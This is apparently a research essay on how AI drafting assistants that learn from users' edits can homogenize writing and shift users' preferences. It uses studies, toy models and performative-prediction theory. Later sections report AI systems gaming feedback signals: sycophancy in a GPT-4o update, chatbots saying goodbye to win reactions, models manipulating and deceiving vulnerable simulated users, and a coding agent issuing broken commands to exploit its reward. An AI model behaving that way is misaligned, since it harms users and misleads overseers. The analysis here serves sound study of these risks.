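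People often show good judgement when they change their minds after reading something. If a draft offers the client two alternative times, the user may realise that this saves the client a reply and want to do it from then on. This new preference is better informed, and an assistant that ignored it to protect the user from influence would serve them badly. The writer who accepted the critical suggestions could also say their new view is better informed, because fake news and harassment are real problems.

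The idea that people construct their preferences supports this reply. If the user had no earlier preference, the draft can't have distorted one, and what matters is whether the user formed the new preference sensibly. Slovic says people can justify their decisions in quite different ways, all of them legitimate if they have been thought through. Slovic also cites the philosopher MacLean on doctors, who help form their patients' preferences whenever they explain a treatment. MacLean says they should do this consciously and without dominating the patient.

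The weaker effect of the fixed list and the failure of the warnings both give some reason to doubt that good arguments caused the whole change. Someone weighing reasons should take advice less seriously once they know it is one-sided, or at least look for what it leaves out.

Jakesch and colleagues assigned people to assistants at random, and the views of similar people shifted in opposite directions depending on which assistant they got. Each group may have read true and relevant points, but the direction of the shift depended on the researchers' instructions to the model, not on which side had the better case. Most of the writers also thought the suggestions were balanced, so they had no reason to look for arguments for the other side.

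A formal draft can mislead in the same way without containing anything false. A user who sees one competent formal email may conclude that this is how people write to clients. If they had also seen a competent casual email and still chosen the formal one, they would have had better grounds for that conclusion, and it would be much easier to say that good reasons had persuaded them.

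## Whether writing becomes more alike, and why

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of texts across different writers. An assistant can cause it by drafting for many people at once. If thousands of users get email drafts near 8 and each makes only small changes, their emails will end up close together, even if what they would have written alone ranges from 1 to 9. Any of the four accounts could explain homogenization, and it can mislead a preference learner that pools edits from many users.

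### Measuring variety

The simplest measure is lexical variety, often calculated as the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "Thank you, thank you all" has three different words out of five, for a ratio of 0.6. The ratio falls as texts get longer, so some researchers use versions that correct for length. Lexical variety describes one text at a time, so it can rise even as writers become more alike, for example if an assistant gives all of them the same five synonyms for "good".

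To measure how alike writers are, researchers usually have a language model convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar numbers. They then calculate the cosine similarity between each pair of writers' embeddings, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction, and average it over all pairs. A higher average means less variety. Depending on the model, embeddings capture mainly meaning or mainly style. Other researchers count the phrases that different writers share, or have a language model list each text's main ideas and compare only those.

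The result can depend on how similarity is measured. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI suggestion wrote text that was closer to it in wording, structure and sentiment, but not consistently closer in meaning.

Variety can fall even when every text improves. Suppose one user wants emails at a formality of 3 and another wants them at 7. Writing alone, both overshoot and produce a 1 and a 9, so each email is two points from what its writer wanted. An assistant then offers both of them a draft at 5, which they edit to 4 and 6. Each email is now one point off, but the gap between them has shrunk from 8 points to 2. The users' preferences are 4 points apart, so 4 of the 6 lost points were error and the other 2 were a real difference in taste.

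### Indian and American writers

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether an AI assistant that favours American culture makes Indians write more like Americans. They recruited 60 people from India and 58 from the US, all of whom had lived in their own country since birth. Each person wrote at least 50 words in English on a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival or holiday, plus an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without AI. The others saw a suggestion of up to ten words from GPT-4o whenever they paused, which they could accept by pressing a key. Nobody had instructed GPT-4o to favour American culture, but the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

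The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same subject was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts also became more alike within each country. To find out whose writing had changed, the researchers compared assisted writers from one country with unaided writers from the other. Suggestions brought Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, and American writing 0.12 closer to unaided Indian writing. Both effects are small. The significance tests also treat every pair of texts as separate evidence, although each text belongs to dozens of pairs, so they make the results look more certain than they are.

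A second test measured how well a simple statistical model could predict the writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% for unaided texts to 83.5% for assisted ones. Foods and festivals can reveal a writer's country, so the emails to the boss are a better test of style. For those, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, and always answering "India" would have been 55% accurate. There were only 118 emails, but a drop that large is hard to dismiss. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups. The suggestions did raise the Indian writers' type-token ratio, a measure of lexical variety, to match the Americans', so greater variety was part of the convergence.

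Indian participants changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans, and none of them ended up writing about the first public figure GPT-4o suggested. The suggestions changed their descriptions more often than their subjects. Those who wrote about the festival of Diwali without assistance often mentioned its religious meaning and rituals, such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with it tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Unaided descriptions of biryani named regional styles and side dishes, while assisted ones praised its rich flavours. In one example of a changed subject, sushi was the favourite food in three of the 36 assisted texts, though no Indian participant chose it when writing alone.

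The suggestions therefore affected more than the foods and festivals people named. It is less clear whether they affected the words people typed themselves. On average, 53% of an Indian participant's text came from GPT-4o, and Agarwal and colleagues did not analyse the rest separately. Bhat and colleagues did find suggested topics in text that people had typed, so the suggestions probably had some influence on typed text here too. Haste may also explain part of the missing detail, since Indian participants with suggestions took three minutes per task, while those without took more than four and a half.

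### Shared drafts and individual edits

Earlier experiments had found that other kinds of writing also became more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays by different people became more similar when the writers had help from a model trained to follow instructions. Anderson and colleagues found the same with brainstorming, although each person felt more productive. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write eight-sentence stories, and some could get up to five short story ideas from an AI. The ideas made individual stories better but made the stories more alike. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, which Doshi and Hauser co-wrote, reports the same pattern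 in caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

One reason is that AI-written texts resemble each other. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) cites work by Moon and colleagues on 2,200 college admissions essays, in which human writing added two to eight times as much variety of meaning to the collection as GPT-4's writing. Adjusting GPT-4's prompts and settings did not close the gap. People who use the same model are therefore likely to start from similar drafts.

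Editing restores some of the variety. In Baumler and colleagues' study, edited drafts of wedding vows and apologies varied more in style than the raw drafts, but less than texts people wrote alone. A person's edited text was also closer in style to other people's edited texts than to that person's unaided writing, though the unaided texts were for different tasks. The edits themselves moved each draft towards its writer's own style, so the remaining similarity came from the text people left unchanged. Editors of machine translations similarly restore only part of the vocabulary that the drafts lack.

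Individual users can't see this convergence. Someone who keeps a polished sentence in a wedding speech can't tell that a hundred other people kept it too. They may approve of the sentence and still object to the convergence, especially if they care about originality. In the same study, people who preferred to write alone put more weight on the drafts' lack of originality than people who preferred to edit.

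### Help that preserves variety

AI assistance doesn't always make people's ideas converge. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, analysed short argumentative and creative essays by 247 people. Some wrote alone, some had one assistant, and some had two assistants with different models and roles. For argumentative essays, for example, one assistant raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence. The assistants gave brief feedback as people wrote and did not draft whole essays.

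| Condition | Average similarity of ideas between essays | Improvement in quality over writing alone, on a 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.735 | – |
| One assistant | 0.748 | 0.33 |
| Two assistants | 0.737 | 0.23 |

Essays improved with either one assistant or two, but their ideas became significantly more alike only with one. The difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance (p = 0.065), and all the differences in similarity are small. The design also doesn't separate the effect of adding a second model from the effect of dividing the roles, so either could have preserved the variety. People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

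Varying the suggestions may also keep writing from becoming more alike. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, and some saw seven ideas drawn at random from a pool of 20 that GPT-4o had written. As a group, their ideas were about as varied as those of people who had no help. The paper's two possible explanations are that different people saw different ideas and that they didn't adopt many of them.

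These results suggest that AI help doesn't inevitably make writing more alike. They are consistent with the idea that people's writing converges because they share a starting point, but they don't show why people stay near it.

### Changes in published writing

Other researchers have compared texts written before and after chatbots became common. Their collections contain real documents from many more people, but nobody assigned the writers to use AI, so anything else that changed over the same years could explain any differences.

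Several comparisons suggest that writing is becoming more alike. According to Kosch and colleagues, Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that writing had become more uniform and less complex while its core content stayed the same. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) cites a similar finding for essays from online courses. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found weaker traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts written since AI tools spread than in earlier ones. When the researchers had a language model rewrite all the abstracts, the traces weakened much further. They treat that result as an upper limit on AI's effect, because many authors don't use AI and others use it only for parts of a text.

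Kosch and colleagues reached a different conclusion about their own field. They analysed the full text of 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Only the papers from 2024 onwards could have drawn on widely available AI writing tools. On a measure that corrects for length, vocabulary within papers was 18.9% more varied in 2024–2026 than in the three years before. Variety within papers is little evidence of whether authors became more alike, so the researchers also measured the share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper. That share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% for about a decade, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began three years before AI could have caused it, and the share fell when AI use was probably at its highest.

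Trends differ between individual words. "Delve", which many readers associate with AI, rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 between 2022 and 2024, and reached 1.23 in 2026. Authors may have learned to delete "delve" once it became widely known as a sign of AI, while leaving less well-known habits alone. That would fit the explanation that people edit lightly because they fail to notice what they would otherwise change. But newer models may also produce "delve" less often.

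Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, followed 2,100 writers on the chat platform Discord from 2021 to 2024. They scored each text by how much better a recent language model predicted it than a model trained only on older text did, and treated higher scores as more AI-like. About 18% of the writers moved towards AI-like writing, 21% kept their writing distinct from it, and 41% changed only moderately. The average score rose by 23% by mid-2023 and later fell to 18% below its peak. Scores for computer science papers rose and fell less. Doshi and Li suggest that people began avoiding a style that had become stigmatised, but their data don't include the writers' reasons.

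The experiments show that AI assistance can make texts more alike within a session. Trends in published writing are too mixed to show that this leads to steady convergence there. Field-wide averages also include people who don't use AI, and CHI nearly tripled in size over the years studied, bringing in new authors who may write differently.

### After people stop using the assistant

People's writing could become more alike because people hold back similar edits they would otherwise make, approve of the same polished prose, or acquire the same taste. These explanations lead to different predictions about how people will write when they go back to writing without AI.

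| Account | Why assisted texts become alike | What happens to unaided texts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Edits reveal what users already wanted | People wanted similar texts but varied in their ability to write them | They are as varied as before, unless people have learned from the drafts |
| Drafts hold edits back | Everyone stops near the same draft | They are as varied as before, perhaps once the draft's wording has faded from memory |
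| Users approve of the draft | Everyone likes the same qualities | They are as varied as before if people can't reproduce those qualities, and more alike if they can |
| Drafts change users | Everyone's taste moves towards the draft | They stay more alike for as long as the new taste lasts |

If writing became fully as varied as it was before, that would be evidence against a lasting change in taste, but it wouldn't help distinguish between the other three explanations. If writing stayed similar, the cause would still be unclear, because people can learn a technique without changing what they like.

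Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, ran the longest test. They had 61 students do creative tasks every day for a week, including listing unusual uses for an object. From day 2 to day 6, 31 of the students used ChatGPT. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on the first and last days, and again about a month later. The next table shows the average similarity between students' lists of uses. The value for days 2 to 6 is the average of the daily figures.

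| | Students who never used ChatGPT | Students who used it on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, all alone | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2–6 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7, all alone | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30, all alone | 0.33 | 0.39 |

ChatGPT opened a gap of about 0.13 between the groups. On day 7 the gap was 0.03, so most of the convergence disappeared as soon as the students worked alone. On day 30 it was 0.06, which was statistically significant. The paper's full title says that homogeneity "persists", but the gap on day 30 was less than half its original size. The gap also grew between day 7 and day 30, which is odd because the experiment had no ChatGPT sessions in those weeks. The students worked on a different object each time, and the choice of object may have affected the gap.

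The quality of the students' ideas fell back to roughly the level of the group that had never used ChatGPT, but the students seem to have kept a little of the similarity. That looks more like a habit than approval. If they had absorbed what was good about ChatGPT's ideas, as the approval account allows, they should have kept some of the improvement too.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* tested a much shorter delay with 460 people. Some had seen GPT-4o's ideas for three objects, and others had seen general strategies for coming up with ideas. After a one-minute computer game, everyone worked alone on a new object. The paper reports that ideas remained similar only among people who had seen strategies. A strategy can be reused on any object, but a list of uses for a tyre is little help with a bottle. Reuse of a method therefore explains this result more easily than a change in what people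 find creative.

Both experiments concern ideas, but essays are more like edited drafts. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people write essays over three sessions with an AI model, a search engine or no tools. In a fourth session, which only 18 people attended, those who had used the AI wrote without it, and those who had used no tools wrote with it. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, point out that some comparisons by topic used only two to four essays per group, too few to identify stable patterns in language. People also wrote on prompts they had seen before, so familiarity could have affected their essays.

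Speech provides some indirect evidence, since people usually talk without a draft. Kosch and colleagues cite a finding by Yakura and colleagues that words typical of AI became more common in unscripted academic podcasts after ChatGPT's release. Speakers had evidently picked up these words, either by using AI themselves or by reading and hearing the words elsewhere. But adopting a word like "underscore" is a much smaller change than coming to prefer formal emails.

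None of these studies measured whether people who had edited AI drafts for weeks kept the drafts' style when they went back to writing alone, so it is still unclear whether convergence in style lasts. For ideas, the evidence suggests that most convergence depends on having the assistant at hand, though a little may remain without it. This fits better with people not making edits they wanted, or approving text they couldn't produce themselves, than with a large and lasting change in taste.

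### Mistaking shared wording for a shared preference

A preference learner faces this problem even with a single stock phrase. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed people about writing emails with AI for *PersonaMail*. One interviewee complained that language models always start with "I hope this message finds you well", and reported always replacing it with their own greeting. "Finds you well" was also among the most common suggestions for the leave-request email in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

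Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant opens emails for 100 users with this greeting. Of these users, 20 dislike it enough to replace it and 80 leave it in, including 10 who would have written it themselves. A model that imitates the sent emails will learn to use the greeting 80% of the time. Preference training learns only from the 20 emails in which someone removed the greeting, so the model comes to avoid it, even though 10 people wanted it. Neither method recovers the 10% rate at which users would have written the greeting without the assistant.

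Collecting edits from more people would not correct the error. If each user had an unrelated reason for keeping or changing a phrase, many of these individual differences would cancel out in a large sample. But all the users started from the same greeting, which made them all more likely to keep it. With 10,000 users, the share who kept it might still be 80%, and the developer would be more confident in the wrong figure.

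Convergence also hides differences between users. In the example of the two emails, the learner receives a 4 and a 6 from people who want a 3 and a 7, so it underestimates how much their tastes differ and is less likely to adapt to either of them. The same could happen with whole groups. A company that pooled only the assisted leave requests from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment might conclude that Indian and American employees write to their bosses in almost the same way. But a simple model identified the writer's country from the unaided requests 83% of the time.

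## What happens to a system that learns from edits it has influenced

If an assistant infers the wrong preference from a user's edit, its next draft will reflect that error, and the user will edit that draft too. Over many emails the error may fade, because the user corrects a little more of it each time. But the user may instead gradually come to want what the assistant drafts, so that the inferred preference becomes correct. Proofs that systems can learn from edits, such as those for coactive learning, rule this out by assuming that the user's preference never changes.

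### A simple model of the loop

A small model shows how correction and influence combine. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let p be the formality the user wants, d the formality of the draft, and a the share of the gap between them that survives editing, whether through haste, oversight or anything else. The user sends an email with formality e:

e = p + a(d − p)

Reading and reworking the draft also moves the user's preference towards it by a small share of the gap, m:

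new p = p + m(d − p)

The assistant then copies the edited email, so the next draft is e. Subtracting the new preference from the new draft gives the new gap:

new gap = (a − m) × (d − p)

If a is below 1 and m lies between 0 and a, the gap shrinks by this factor every round until the draft and the preference meet. In each round the preference moves by m times the current gap, and these shrinking moves add up to:

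total shift in preference = m / (1 − a + m) × first gap

In the email example, p starts at 2, d starts at 8 and a is 0.9. If reading drafts never changes what the user wants, m is 0 and the drafts slowly approach 2. The user sends 7.4, then 6.86, then 6.37, and after 17 emails the draft is still at 3.

Suppose that m is 0.05. In each round, the user moves the draft 10% of the way towards their preference, and the draft moves their preference 5% of the way towards it. The draft and the preference meet a third of the way up, at 4. If the user edits more thoroughly, with a at 0.5, the drafts settle near 2.5. Stronger anchoring therefore leads to a larger lasting shift in preference for the same m, because the user spends longer reading formal drafts.

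Slow learning has a similar effect. An assistant that moved only halfway from its draft to the edited email each time would settle at 5. One that moved twice as far as the edit, treating the edit as a sign of which way to move, would settle at 3.2.

The model also assumes that shifts in preference are permanent, although the students in Simon and colleagues' experiments mostly returned to their earlier ratings within a week. Suppose that after each email the user's preference also drifts back by 1% of its distance from 2. The drafts then eventually return to 2, but very slowly. Once the draft and the preference have nearly met, it takes about 106 more emails to halve their remaining distance from 2.

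Nobody knows a realistic value for m, because the experiments on preference shift measured opinions rather than tastes in writing. The model shows only that m doesn't have to be large to matter, because its effect depends on how it compares with 1 − a, the share of the gap that the user corrects.

### Two users with the same log

One user's preference moved from 2 to 4, while another user wanted a 4 all along and made edits that leave 85% of the gap in place.

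| Email | Draft | Sent | What the persuaded user wants | What the steady user wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.89 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.89 | 6.46 | 2.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 4.93 | 4.79 | 3.54 | 4 |
| 20 | 4.18 | 4.16 | 3.91 | 4 |

Both users receive the same drafts and send the same emails, so the assistant's logs for them are identical. The assistant has served the steady user well, though slowly. But it has changed the persuaded user's preference and then satisfied the new one.

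The logs match because they provide only two independent numbers, the size of the first edit (0.6) and the rate at which edits shrink (15% per email). The model has three unknowns, which are a, m and the user's original preference. A user who originally wanted a 0 would produce the same log if a were 0.925 and m were 0.075. A user who originally wanted a 6 and liked formality less with every formal draft would also produce it if a were 0.7 and m were −0.15.

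More emails of the same kind would not help. Real drafts and edits also vary for reasons outside the model, and an analyst might use that variation, but only by relying on strong assumptions about how preferences change.

### Stopping at the nearest acceptable text

In the model so far, users correct part of any gap, however small. But a user who edits minimally stops at the nearest acceptable text.

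Suppose the user wants a 2 but accepts anything from 1 to 7.4. If the first draft is at 8, the user edits it to 7.4, the assistant copies that, and no later draft gets edited. If the first draft is at 5, the drafts stay at 5. If it is at 0, they settle at 1. Three assistants could therefore infer three different preferences from the same user, who would accept all their later drafts unedited.

This case may be common, since Röttger and colleagues' writers left most of the AI paragraphs unedited.

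If reading drafts also changes preferences, an acceptable draft can have more influence than one that the user keeps correcting. The draft stays at 7.4, so the gap closes only as the user's preference moves toward it. With m at 0.05, the user would want about 4.8 after 14 unedited emails and would eventually want 7.4. This assumes that unedited drafts keep influencing people, which may not be true of someone who barely reads them.

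### What smaller edits mean

Edit distance can fall because drafts are getting better, because users are tired, or because users have changed. Developers usually assume the first. The next table uses the change in formality as a stand-in for edit distance. At first the draft's formality is 8, the user wants 2 and *a* is 0.9, so the edit is 0.6. Later the edit is only 0.3, for one of these three reasons.

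| What changed | Draft | What the user wants | a | Sent | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drafts improved | 5 | 2 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| The user got tired of editing | 8 | 2 | 0.95 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| The drafts changed the user's preference | 8 | 5 | 0.9 | 7.7 | 0.3 |

A developer who looked at the drafts as well as the edits could recognise the improvement, but not tell fatigue from influence.

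Several causes often act together. For the persuaded user, the gap shrinks from 6 points to 5.1 after the first email. The better draft accounts for 0.6 points of that reduction and the change in preference for 0.3. A third of the apparent progress therefore comes from the user adapting to the assistant, in this round and every later one.

Influence also lowers the total amount of editing. A user whose preference stays at 2 edits the drafts down from 8 to 2, a total of six points, while the persuaded user edits them down only to 4, or four points. Suppose one version of the assistant adds a note to each draft explaining that clients expect formality, and the note raises m from 0 to 0.05. This version would receive a third less in penalties than one without the note, although its drafts would end up further from what the user originally wanted.

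An assistant that copies the last edit has no incentive to favour the persuasive version, but one that tries different versions and keeps whichever needs less editing does. Misra and colleagues propose a procedure of this second kind. They train several models on the same edits by different methods, then let an algorithm choose among them during use. The algorithm favours models whose drafts need less editing, but occasionally tries the others. This is sensible in their analysis, which assumes that the way users edit stays fixed. With real users, the algorithm could also favour a model because it persuades or tires people.

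The incentive is stronger for a system that plans ahead, since it can give up some reward now to make users easier to please later. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes a simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which even a simple algorithm of this type learned to change users' preferences. The simulated users became more polarized when they saw opposing political views, and the algorithm exploited that. The result shows that a system can act on the incentive when it has the opportunity, but it doesn't show that drafts provide that opportunity.

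### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers call such loops performative prediction, because the predictions change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining, so Perdomo and colleagues asked what happens when they retrain repeatedly.

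They distinguish two kinds of model. A stable model makes the best predictions for the data its own use produces, so retraining on that data would return the same model. An optimal model has the lowest error of all models when each is judged on the data its own use produces.

One of their examples, a biased coin whose bias also depends on the forecast, shows how a stable forecast can differ from the one with the lowest error. With numbers chosen for illustration, the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast has no effect, but a forecast of 70% raises the true rate to 74%. Retraining the forecaster on the new flips gives a forecast of 74%, which raises the true rate to 74.8%, and so on until the forecast and the true rate both settle at 75%. That forecast is stable and correct, but a forecast of 83% would have a lower average squared error. It would overstate the true rate, which would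 be about 77%, but it would also make the coin more predictable, which more than offsets the loss in accuracy. Minimizing error therefore rewards deliberate influence, much as minimizing total edit distance does.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data don't respond too strongly. For squared error, the data must shift by less than one unit for each unit of change in the model. In the email model without preference shift, raising the draft by one point raises the sent email by a, so the condition is that a is below 1. This holds as long as the user corrects at least some of the gap between the draft and what they want. Retraining then leads to what the user wanted from the start, though anchoring slows it down.

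This theory assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data, which fails if earlier drafts have changed the user. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the data depend on both the population's previous state and the current model. In one of its examples, each new outcome equals 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the current prediction. If ε is 0.25, retraining settles at a prediction of 2 from any starting point. If ε is 0.6, the predictions grow forever, although that value would be safe under the theory without history.

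*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes an equilibrium roughly as a state in which users have stopped adapting and the model is the best one for the adapted users. In the email model with lasting preference shift, every level of formality meets both conditions. Someone who has come to want a 4 and receives drafts at 4 has nothing to edit and no reason to change, and the same is true of someone who wants a 2 and receives drafts at 2. The equilibrium a user reaches depends on the first draft as well as on the user's original preference.

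Edit distance can't rank these equilibria, because it is zero at all of them. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) argues that stability guarantees little when predictions are self-fulfilling, and describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest error. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends stability to data that depend on every model a developer has released. Even then, the test is whether some fixed model would have had a lower loss on the resulting data, so a system could pass by predicting exactly what it had led people to want.

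*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender that treats tastes as fixed when they actually shift toward what it recommends. Under some conditions, it still learns what the population prefers. But the more it recommends only what it already predicts people will like, the more it can polarize their tastes. An email assistant that always drafts its current best guess is an extreme case, since the user never sees the alternatives.

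### Assistants trained on acceptance

Companies already run loops like this with code. Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept with one key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trains the feature on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

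They give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is q, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) = q − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

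The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the benefit seems to have come from interrupting people less often with suggestions they would have rejected, and a change in what programmers wanted would not easily explain that.

The reward for an accepted suggestion is the same whatever the user's reason for accepting it. A suggestion with a 20% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.05, and one with a 30% chance has 0.05, whether the extra acceptances come from better code or from code that users accept with less scrutiny. Rejections can be just as ambiguous. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source recreation of Cursor's method, the software records a rejection if the user hasn't accepted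 within 10 seconds, so someone who checks a suggestion for 11 seconds and then decides to use it is recorded as having rejected it.

GitHub trains the model behind a similar Copilot feature differently, using another AI model to grade its suggestions against written criteria. Staff revise the criteria as they find new kinds of unhelpful edit. GitHub measures users' reactions later, by testing promising versions on a small share of real requests and tracking how often developers accept or hide suggestions. In the November release, the acceptance rate rose by 26.5% and the hiding rate fell by 25.6%, while the model showed 24.5% fewer suggestions. Nearly thirty candidates had failed to replace the previous version over the summer.

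Choosing among thirty versions of a model by acceptance shapes it less than rewarding it for every accepted suggestion, but still favours whatever people accept. GitHub is also exploring a version that becomes more or less assertive with each developer, based on what they accept, dismiss or ignore. A developer who accepts suggestions out of tiredness could then get more of them.

Writing about Composer, Cursor's coding agent, Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with exploiting its reward, because they are trying to get things done. They describe how Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because training discarded those examples instead of penalizing them. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

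Their argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, a condition they state themselves. Code gives some protection, because a program that doesn't work will eventually annoy someone, whatever they thought of it at first. An email that is more formal than its sender once wanted doesn't fail in a comparable way. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, which can reveal a bad edit but not a change in someone's taste over several months. But fast updates also reduce the time users spend with drafts that don't suit them, which limits the shift in the email model.

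Neither company's account compares assisted code with what the same programmers would have written alone. Better suggestions could explain the reported gains, and the gains are not direct evidence that the programmers' preferences shifted.

### Optimizing for approval

Chatbot developers have gone further in training on users' reactions, and their results show that these reactions can improve while the assistant gets worse. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can add to a reply. They had some reason to trust this signal, since people who sent more of these reactions were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. They compared two versions with a baseline, each on at least a million prompts from real users.

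| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained models said goodbye more often, sometimes to people who hadn't finished, and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The helpfulness score is also an imperfect standard, because it came from a model trained on paid annotators' judgements, but most users clearly did not want repeated goodbyes.

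OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company says the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the signal that had limited flattery. Users in a test seemed to like the update, but some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. The company had made several changes at once, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed.

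In these cases the models found replies that people reward, but they didn't necessarily change what people wanted. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested something closer to influence. In one simulation, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If the user goes ahead, they have a good experience and rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. Training on these ratings taught the model to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, and designed the users to be exploitable.

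Another of their results is more relevant to a large service. In simulated therapy conversations, they made only 2% of users easy to influence in this way. The model learned to recognise those users from their backgrounds and encouraged their harmful wishes, while treating everyone else appropriately. The change would barely affect an average across all users. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

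In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. Some people repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a partner or relative and sent its messages with little or no change. Severe forms of the problems they looked for each occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up than average.

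The researchers also found about 50 cases in which people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many of these people quickly regretted it, and some said "it wasn't me" or wished they had trusted their own intuition. A preference learner would count any message sent unchanged as a perfect draft. The number of regretted messages is unknown, because the analysis could detect regret only when someone returned to the same conversation to express it.

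## Experiments that separate prior preferences from the draft's influence

The persuaded user and the steady user produce identical logs because the assistant bases each draft on their earlier edits. A researcher can break this link by choosing drafts at random, and can also collect text that people don't write in ordinary use. Economists have studied a similar problem with default options, such as a pre-ticked box on a form. People who leave it ticked may agree with the option or may never have thought about it. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, worked out what such choices still reveal about preferences.

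### A method for choices that depend on defaults

Goldin and Reck call a feature of a decision a frame if it can affect what people choose but not what they want. In their main example, a company asks customers for permission to use their data for advertising. When customers have to opt in, 40% give permission, and when they have to opt out, 65% do. Someone who goes along with the default may or may not want it, but someone who goes against it has made an active choice. The method starts with these people and makes four assumptions:

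- The frame leaves preferences unchanged.
- Who gets which frame is unrelated to how people would choose. Random assignment guarantees this.
- People who would choose the same option under either frame prefer that option.
- The frame pulls everyone the same way. Making an option the default may lead people to take it, but never leads anyone to reject it.

Goldin and Reck don't discuss AI drafts, but their numbers can illustrate how the method would apply to such drafts. Suppose an assistant drafts one email for each user and randomly decides whether to include a formal greeting. The greeting appears in 65% of final emails when the draft included it and in 40% when it didn't.

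1. When the draft has the greeting, 35% of users remove it. By the fourth assumption, they wouldn't have added it to a draft without one, so their emails would lack it either way.
2. When the draft has no greeting, 40% of users add it. They would also have kept one that was already there.
3. Because assignment is random, both percentages apply to all users. The draft therefore makes no difference to 40% + 35% = 75% of them, and the other 25% go along with whichever draft they get.
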